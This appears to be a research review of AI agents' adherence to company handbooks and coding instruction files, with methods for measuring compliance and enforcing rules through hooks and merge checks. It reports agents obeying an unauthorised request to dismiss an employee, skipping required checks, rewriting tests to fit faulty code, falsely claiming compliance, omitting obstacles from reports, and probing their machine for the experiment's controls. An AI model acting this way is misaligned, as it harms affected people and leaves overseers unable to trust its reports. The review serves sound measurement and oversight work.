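Agents can still fail badly at checks that a written policy requires. Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HANDBOOK.md* with 65 office tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. These aren't coding tasks, but the company handbook serves much the same purpose as an instruction file. The requests are short, with a median of 53 words, and the handbook defines what counts as doing each task properly.

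Experts wrote ten handbooks. Each task uses its own altered version of a handbook, with different approvers, thresholds or deadlines, so an agent can't rely on a version it remembers. The handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages and are PDF, Word or HTML files, which the agent has to open with a tool. The agent also has mock email, chat, calendar and other services, and an average run takes about 30 tool calls.

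Programs check the final state of the files and services against 824 criteria, 592 for required results and 232 for forbidden ones. The grading uses no language model. A trial passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, about 13 on average.

Panavas and colleagues ran 30 configurations of 20 models four times on each task. In July 2026 the best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21.9%, and the lowest score was 0.8%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so current models may do better.

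Many failed trials missed only one criterion. Forgiving a single miss raised Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%, and GPT-5.5's from 21.5% to about 32%. More reasoning raised Opus 4.8's score by 3 points, made no difference for GPT-5.5, and lowered GLM 5.2's score by nearly 3 points.

Panavas and colleagues then read failed trajectories and found four recurring patterns. In one, the agent followed a request inside the environment instead of the handbook. A vice president without the necessary authority ordered an employee's dismissal, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial they examined. In one of those trials, it searched for the written authorisation that the handbook required, found none and went ahead.

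In another pattern, the agent ran a required check and then acted against the result. The handbook required a manager to approve any unresolved item above $5,000, but an employee had approved their own $7,500 expense. Opus 4.8 looked up the employee's role, then confused the employee with the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the item.

Agents also skipped checks altogether. A medical handbook prohibited submitting a case with laboratory results more than six months old. In one case, the results were a day too old, and the date was in the filename. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the case without opening the file and reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

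That report is an example of the last pattern. In nearly every failed trajectory, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

Panavas and colleagues don't count how many failures fit each pattern, so it is unclear whether skipping a check is more common than ignoring its result. They also didn't compare models before and after training, so their findings don't show what caused the failures.

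### Weak and disregarded checks in coding

Studies of coding agents provide more counts, and in one of them outright skipping is clearly the smaller problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, without telling them whether the earlier stages worked. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour at each of 263 stages, which gives 2,630 attempts in total:

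| Agent's last test result | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 73.8% | 52.7% |
| Failed | 14.0% | 45.2% |
| No test or no clear result | about 12% | about 43% |

The last row follows by subtraction. At most about 12% of attempts ended without any test, while more than a third ended with a passing test but code that failed the hidden tests. A passing test was even weaker evidence of correct code when the previous stage had failed. Agents finished 713 such attempts with a passing test, but only 24.5% of them passed the hidden tests.

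Poor coverage explains only part of this. When an agent's checks covered every requirement, 54.9% of attempts passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some. An agent can also test the right behaviour but expect the wrong result. One researcher examined 60 attempts in which the agent had tested every requirement, seen its own tests pass and still failed. In 34 of them, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation the agent missed. In the other 26, that expectation followed from the specification or the existing code.

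Agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. In 321 of the 367 attempts that ended with a failing test, they called the failure unrelated or already present. They checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 attempts. Some dismissals were probably right, since 45.2% of attempts with a failing test passed the hidden tests. Language models labelled the trajectories, but a researcher who independently labelled a sample agreed with them on 41 of 44 judgments about the evidence for a dismissal.

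Chen and colleagues found that agents similarly failed to act on evidence in the repair tasks that were impossible without outside help. Agents collected enough evidence of the obstacle in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. When they had no tool for handing the problem over, they then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. Chen and colleagues attribute this persistence to training for completion, but they didn't train a model to test that.

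The faults in weak checks can be quite specific. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined 249 incorrect programs that agents had submitted for engineering simulations. One program could have several faults in its checking:

| Fault in the agent's checking | Programs |
|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 182 (73.1%) |
| The checks covered only general properties, such as symmetry | 175 (70.3%) |
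| The tests and the program shared an error | 71 (28.5%) |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 (12.0%) |
| The agent did not test its last edit | 15 (6.0%) |
| The tests accepted badly wrong values | 11 (4.4%) |

In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a margin of error larger than the movement it was supposed to calculate, so a program that always answered zero would have passed. In another, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its own mistake.

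These shares cover only failed programs, and one of the two harnesses blocked submission until the agent had successfully run some code, which would have prevented some skipping. The labels are also uncertain, because three judge models agreed on only 104 of the 249 programs and a fourth model decided the labels for the rest.

Even a project's own test can pass while the bug remains. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a `flush` method that should have sent waiting output on at once but had no effect. An agent built on Qwen added a flush to the separate `write` method and left `flush` broken. The official test still passed because it also called `write` and only checked whether any flush had happened.

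An agent may also recognise that its check is unsound and carry on. *ANTE* (2026) quotes an agent that wrote "My tracing approach is flawed", still declared the fix clear, and submitted it at the next step. The fix passed none of the six target tests. This single example doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

Since so many checks are weak, an instruction to test more may achieve little. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. On two of the tasks, they added an instruction to write extra test cases and run the result from start to finish. Average scores rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on the other, but with three builds per condition, either rise could be ordinary variation between builds. If that result is typical, the expected gain from obeying a rule like rule 1 is small, and a length penalty could easily outweigh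 it.

### Unsupported completion claims

An unsupported completion claim is a final message in which an agent reports that the work is done or checked, but the trajectory does not support this. Confirmed cases are a small minority in the coding studies. Wang, Qian and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the agents' records and found contradictions in nine (15%). All nine claimed that the work was complete, and none that admitted partial failure was contradicted. Gao describes one unsupported claim in 118 repair attempts. The agent reported a fix even though neither required check had produced a result, because its edit had broken a function that the test program needed.

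The agents that coding agents had modified did worse. Wang, Qian and colleagues received and ran 33 such agents, and 13 of them reported results that contradicted their own logs or saved state.

In *HANDBOOK.md*, by contrast, nearly every failed run ended with a claim of compliance. Both findings can be true because Panavas and colleagues looked only at failures and compared each report with what the agent should have done, while Wang, Qian and colleagues compared reports with the agents' own records. An agent that never notices its mistake can wrongly claim compliance in a report that is consistent with its records. Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples their builders could see, but averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. A builder could report the first score accurately and still leave the user with an agent that barely worked.

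The real rate of false claims may be higher than the confirmed rate. Chen and colleagues required agents declaring a task complete to state whether they had verified the result. Agents declared 5,674 results verified. Their audit supported 37 of these declarations, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved, so anywhere from 0.3% to 99% could be false. In runs with the basic tools where file permissions prevented agents from reading the project's tests, agents marked their work as unverified only 12.1% of the time. In some of the other runs, agents may have properly checked their work with tests they wrote themselves.

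An agent's report can also mislead by leaving something out. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could report the obstacles when told to.

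OpenAI doesn't attribute the omissions to rewards for task completion. In September, OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra's better conduct partly to changes in how it grades behaviour during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also changed the pre-training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the grading.

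### An experiment on the reward itself

The comparisons before and after training show that agents rewarded for passing tests can end up checking their work more. None of the comparisons varies the reward, so they don't show whether a length penalty, or a judge that reads only the final message, would reverse the effect.

To find out, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same tasks and change only the reward. One copy would be rewarded for passing tests, another would also be penalized for length, and a third would also earn points for a final message scored by a judge that can't see the trajectory. Each reward would need several training runs, because the results of a single run can vary by chance.

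All the copies, and the model they started from, would then work on unfamiliar repositories with and without rule 1 in AGENTS.md, to separate a general habit of testing from obedience to the rule. The project's tests should catch the faults in some tasks and miss them in others, so that d varies. For each attempt, the researchers would record whether the agent ran a check after its last edit, whether that check could have revealed the fault, whether the agent repaired or reported what it found, and whether its final message was accurate.

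Detecting a drop from 85% to 77% in the share of attempts where the agent runs the tests would take roughly 370 independent attempts per version. *LEGO-RL* scanned more than that at the start of its training run and again at the end. If only the versions trained with a length penalty stopped running the tests, the cause would be that penalty rather than the reward for completing the task.

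## How to profile adherence one instruction at a time

Any team that uses a coding agent can measure how well the agent follows each rule in the team's instruction file, without training several copies of a model, which few teams can do. The resulting profile has one row for each pair of instruction and agent, where "agent" means a particular model in a particular version of a harness.

### What to record

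| Field | How to measure it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable cases | Count the cases in which the agent could keep or break the rule | Commit for rules about files, trajectory for rules about actions |
| Rate without the instruction | Share of applicable cases that show the behaviour when the file omits the rule | The same |
| Rate with the instruction | The same share when the file includes the rule | The same |
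| Lift | Subtract the rate without from the rate with | None further |
| Added tool calls and time | Compare runs with and without the rule | Trajectory |
| Effect on hidden tests | Run tests the agent can't see on its final code | Commit |
| Type | Classify the rule as additive or restraint | Text of the rule |
| Change over the session | Track compliance from the first opportunity to the last | Trajectory |
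| Truth of the final report | Compare each claim with the commands and their output | Trajectory |

The trajectory has to include what the harness sent to the model, because harnesses add text that the developer never sees. Ding and colleagues captured this input by routing every request through a proxy that saved the request and the reply. The log should also identify the model. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex CLI ran its default model instead of the planned one, and Gemini CLI recorded two model names within a single step 62 times.

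An instruction file can change how often an instruction applies. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes asked a question instead of writing code. It wrote code in 82 of 100 sessions with a CLAUDE.md and in 30 of 50 without one. The sessions with code may therefore differ in more than whether the agent was given the rule, so a profile should also report the share of sessions in which the instruction never applied.

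Researchers are most likely to misread how adherence changes over a session when they compare long sessions with short ones. Ding and colleagues found that most models completed fewer tasks without a breach as the number of turns grew, but harder tasks also take more turns, so difficulty may explain some of the decline. McMillan avoided this problem by tracking compliance within each session. Functions in the finished code may not appear in the order the agent wrote them, so McMillan recovered that order from the log of tool calls.

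*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* compares the agent's final report with its command log. If an agent wrote "all tests pass" and the log contained no matching check, the researchers counted a breach of the verification rule and recorded the false claim separately. Searching messages for set phrases is less reliable. Dhuri's search found only 7 of the 28 messages that readers eventually confirmed as asking a person for permission.

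### Lift

Three results from the same study, each measured with and without the rule quoted in AGENTS.md, show why a high compliance rate can mislead. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published counts, assuming the runs are independent.

| Agent and rule | Unaided | Quoted | Lift | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, verification | 23/25 (92%) | 23/25 (92%) | 0 points | −18 to +18 |
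| GPT-5.3-Codex, verification | 1/25 (4%) | 2/26 (8%) | +4 points | −13 to +20 |
| Sonnet 4.6, disclosure | 11/30 (37%) | 23/30 (77%) | +40 points | +15 to +59 |

GPT-5.5 looks the most obedient, but quoting the instruction did not change its behaviour. Quoting it also made almost no difference to GPT-5.3-Codex, which lacked the behaviour without the instruction and did not adopt it when the instruction was quoted. Sonnet 4.6 had a lower final adherence rate than GPT-5.5, but it is the only model for which quoting the instruction clearly worked.

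A lift near zero is weak evidence about obedience when the agent already behaves as the rule requires. From a starting rate of 92%, lift can't exceed 8 points. To find out whether GPT-5.5 follows verification rules or merely verifies its work out of habit, researchers would need a rule that the habit doesn't satisfy, such as one that requires an unusual test command.

The unaided condition also doesn't quite measure adherence without the instruction, because the rule was still in the repository and a few agents opened it. A cleaner baseline replaces the rule everywhere in the repository with a neutral sentence of similar length, as Dhuri did for a whole file.

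A single set of runs can measure several instructions individually. For the date library, a script could include or omit each of the five rules at random in every run. After 160 runs, each rule would have been present in about 80 and absent in about 80. This works as long as the rules don't interfere with each other. Two rules in Dhuri's file did, so any pair that could conflict needs its own comparison.

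### The effect on the code

It is tempting to measure what a rule does to the code by comparing runs that kept it with runs that broke it. But an easy task can make an agent more likely both to keep the rule and to pass the tests. Comparing runs with and without the instruction avoids this, because chance decides which runs receive it. If T₁ and T₀ are the hidden-test pass rates with and without the instruction, and L is its lift, then

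effect of keeping the rule = (T₁ − T₀) / L

Suppose an instruction raises compliance by 40 points and the pass rate by 4 points. Then, in the runs where the agent complied because of the instruction, complying raised the chance of passing by 10 points (4/40). This assumes that the instruction affects the tests only by changing compliance, and the estimate is useless when L, the change in compliance, is close to zero. When the assumption holds and L is large enough, the estimate approximates the reward gap from the discussion of training, before any penalty for length.

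A profile should have a separate row for each agent's effect. Pooled across the four agents Dhuri tested, the rules file lowered the hidden-test pass rate by 7.7 points (interval 2.6 to 13.4). Without Codex CLI, the drop was 1.3 points, and the interval included zero.

### How many runs

An agent that never keeps a rule in n independent runs may still keep it occasionally. The upper end of the 95% interval is

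U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 0 successes in 30 runs, this gives the 11.6% limit mentioned earlier. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 72 runs with no successes, and lowering it to 1% takes 368.

To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart with an 80% chance of success, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 60% adherence rate from an 80% rate takes about 80 runs per arm, and distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 350. Effects on code correctness are just as hard to measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 288 runs could only rule out an instruction file changing correctness by more than about 10 to 15 percentage points.

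These numbers assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task aren't independent. If each task has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.3, eight runs on each of ten tasks provide as much information as about 26 independent runs, while one run on each of 80 tasks provides the full 80. Using the same tasks in both arms largely cancels out differences in difficulty, but not differences in how much the rule matters from task to task.

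McMillan used 50 sessions per condition, ten on each of five tasks. In simulations, this gave at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point change. Fewer sessions were needed than the 80 runs given for a 20-point change because an average session contained about ten functions, each of which could carry the required comment. However, functions from the same session resemble each other. In one baseline without the instruction, none of 524 functions had the comment. The upper limit on the true rate is therefore 0.73% if functions are independent, or about 7% if each of the 50 sessions counts only once.

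Ignoring that results are grouped by repository can change the conclusion. Dhuri tested whether automatic checkers flagged more new problems per 100 lines in the third step of a task than in the first, as they would if the rules had less effect as the task went on. Resampling individual results gave an interval of 0.11 to 4.93 for the increase in flags per 100 lines, which excludes zero. Resampling whole repositories, the method Dhuri had committed to in advance, gave an interval of −0.08 to 4.96, which includes zero.

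Many rules in a real file will have only a handful of applicable cases. A multilevel logistic model can analyse them together:

log-odds of keeping the rule = a + uᵣ + (b + vᵣ)x + wₜ + zₛ

Here x is 1 if the instruction is present and 0 if absent. uᵣ is how common the behaviour is without instruction r, and vᵣ is how far the response to that instruction differs from the average response b. wₜ and zₛ account for differences between tasks and sessions. The model estimates how much instructions vary and pulls the estimates for instructions with little data towards the average. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds* (2018) describes this as adjusting a local estimate in light of the global one.

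How far to pull a rule's estimate toward the average depends on how much adherence varies between rules. Suppose an agent followed a rule in the only case where it applied, and the average across rules is 60%. If that average counts as much as four cases, the estimate is (1 + 2.4)/5, or 68%. But Voria and colleagues found that most rules are either always followed or never followed, so few are near the average. If the average counts as only a quarter of a case, which suits rules split this way, the estimate is (1 + 0.15)/1.25, or 92%. Assuming that rules are similar would make the agent look more erratic than it is.

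### Errors in the scoring

Language models often decide whether an agent kept a rule, and their mistakes don't average out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of kept cases it recognises as kept, and its specificity q₀ is the share of broken cases it recognises as broken. If the true compliance rate is θ, the judge reports on average

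p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a rule that the agent never keeps scores 30%, and one that it always keeps scores 90%. The judge overstates rates below 75% and understates those above. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The constant 1 − q₀ cancels out when lift is calculated, but the judge's errors still shrink the difference. In this example, a true lift of 40 points appears as 24. The constant cancels only if the judge errs at the same rates in both arms. Those rates might differ if, for instance, agents that have seen the rule mention it in their final message and the judge takes the mention as evidence of compliance.

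People therefore need to label a sample from each arm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly advises against sharing one set of error rates across compared models without a justification. The number of labels also limits precision. With the same judge, a true rate of 50%, and 100 labelled cases of each kind, uncertainty about the judge alone leaves a margin of about 9 points either way, however many runs the agent makes. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then using the rest where they reduce the uncertainty most.

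Scripts have error rates too. If a script returns "kept" whenever it finds no violation, but can't recognise the violation, its specificity is zero and the measured lift falls to zero. Most of the scripts that Voria and colleagues accepted passed by default when a commit contained nothing relevant. A safer script has three possible results (kept, broken and not applicable) and returns "kept" only when it finds positive evidence. Researchers can test it on one example of each result before using it. Scripts can also report violations that aren't there. Dhuri's checkers flagged 31 problems in the agents' finished code, all of them false alarms.

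An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In three of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode listed the programs running on its machine. Two of these lists included the command that controlled the experiment, with the names of the experimental conditions, and the third included the filter that blocked forbidden requests. In two of the three runs, OpenCode still tried to cross a boundary, so recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

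Measuring lift corrects for the agent recognizing a test only if that recognition affects runs with and without the rule equally. An odd rule may look like a test, which would raise compliance only in the runs that include it. Researchers can keep the control software outside the agent's machine, use rules that a real project would plausibly have, and search trajectories for remarks about being evaluated. For rules that leave a trace in commits, they can also check the results against ordinary commits.

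### Separating cost from training reward

An agent may skip a check because it takes effort or because checking was seldom rewarded in training. One experiment can vary both. In every version, the rule is to run `make test` before declaring a task done. The command takes two seconds in the fast version and ten minutes in the slow one, and prints the same output in both. The README gives the duration so that the agent knows it before deciding, and the harness must allow ten-minute commands. Since a model may not treat waiting as effort, a further version could split the suite into twelve commands that the agent has to call separately.

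The test suite should catch a mistake that agents often make in half of the tasks, and never run the changed code in the other half. Researchers can sort the tasks beforehand by running the suite on agents' first attempts and seeing how often a failure leads to a repair. The agent must also be able to see which code the tests cover, or it has no reason to treat the two kinds of task differently.

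| What the agent responds to | Fast, useful | Fast, useless | Slow, useful | Slow, useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | High | High | Low | Low |
| Whether checking helps to pass | High | Low | High | Low |
| Both | Highest | Between | Between | Lowest |
| The instruction | High | High | High | High |
| Habit | Same | Same | Same | Same |

An agent that follows a rule because it was told to can have the same adherence rate as one that would have acted that way anyway, so half of the runs in every column should omit the rule. Including the rule would raise the rate substantially for an agent that obeys it, but hardly at all for one that acts from habit.

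Detecting a 20-point difference in lift between the fast and slow versions takes about 630 independent runs. Testing whether that difference depends on how useful the check is takes about four times as many.

The experiment can show what an agent responds to, but not how it came to respond that way. For example, reluctance to run a slow command could come from a length penalty in training. If a lab publishes versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, running the experiment on both would show whether that stage changed the pattern. A disclosure rule makes a useful comparison because disclosure never helps the code pass. If agents write a one-line disclosure but leave out a twenty-field form, effort can explain the difference but the reward for passing can't.

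### Text, hook, linter or merge check

A completed profile helps a team decide which rules can remain as text and which need a check outside the model.

| Pattern in the profile | Where the rule belongs |
|---|---|
| High rate with or without the instruction | Text is optional, with a check if even a rare breach would be expensive |
| Low rate without it, high rate with it | Text |
| High rate at first, falling during the session | Linter after each edit |
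| Low rate despite the text, with breaches visible in files | Linter or merge check |
| Low rate despite the text, with breaches visible only in commands | Hook |
| Low rate despite the text, and the rule requires stopping | Withheld permission or a person's approval |
| Keeping the rule lowers hidden-test results | Text, after a rewrite |

A merge check runs on the project's server and blocks a pull request from merging until the check passes. As *YUL* (2026) explains, a hook can act earlier by blocking a tool call before it runs, and the model then receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try again.

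Reshabh Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, tested whether such checks improve on text. ContextCov is a program that uses language models to turn an instruction file into executable checks. It handles four kinds of rule differently:

- For rules about commands, it puts a small wrapper in front of programs such as npm and refuses forbidden calls.
- For rules about code style, it searches the parsed code for forbidden patterns.
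- For rules about architecture, it builds a graph of which modules import which and looks for forbidden links.
- For rules that depend on a design's intent, a language model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

Sharma ran GPT-5.2 in OpenCode on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. With the rules only in AGENTS.md, 67.0% of the final patches had no violations. That rose to 88.3% with the compiled checks and up to five rounds of feedback. The remaining violations all concerned code style rather than commands or architecture.

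The same checks both guided the agent and scored the result, so the 88.3% partly measures how well the agent satisfied ContextCov's interpretation of the rules. People reviewed a sample of 384 violations that the checks reported in existing code and found that 82.8% were real. Nobody measured how many violations the checks missed. A language model wrote the instruction files from each project's documentation and settings, so they were not the maintainers' own.

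In a third group of runs, a language model reviewed the patch and gave feedback, and only 50.3% of the patches were clean. That figure is doubtful because Sharma reports identical results for these patches under the compiled checks and the reviewer's own verdict (151 clean patches of 300 and 1.01 violations on average). One set may be a copy of the other.

The checks didn't appear to harm the fixes. Agents solved 57.3% of tasks with them and 53.0% without (p = 0.031). Sharma made three such comparisons without correcting for their number, and a simple correction raises the p-value to about 0.09. The average run took 422 seconds with the checks and 328 without.

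By design, ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Its check for "Use pnpm" blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere, even if the maintainer meant only one folder, so a vague rule is more disruptive as a check than as an instruction the agent reads. A filter also works only for actions that someone can list beforehand. Dhuri's filter stopped all 11 forbidden requests that agents sent through it, but it had a fixed list of forbidden addresses.

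Bans and hand-off rules are the hardest to place. Yang, He and Zhou recommend merge checks, required human review, or a bot that closes pull requests written by AI. Maintainers can enforce these on their own server, but they can't install a hook on an outside contributor's computer. An automatic ban has to recognise AI-written work, though, and agents don't always disclose it truthfully. Human review doesn't depend on the agent's honesty in the same way, but it takes up the time that many bans are meant to save maintainers.

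For the date library, a merge check can test for the commit prefix in rule 2. It can also require a maintainer to approve any change to an existing test or to the dependency list. This guards against the results rules 4 and 5 are meant to prevent, but it can't establish that the agent asked first. For rule 3, Yang, He and Zhou suggest that the harness add the disclosure itself, since it can identify which model is running.

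Rule 1 suits a hook that checks the command log for `make test` when the agent tries to finish and sends a message if the command is missing. In RepoComplianceBench, one such message repaired nearly all verification failures, though the researchers who sent it already knew which rule the agent had broken. The server can also run the tests before merging, which protects the project even if the agent never ran them. The hook might hardly ever fire after a team moves from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5, so the team needs to measure adherence again each time it changes models.
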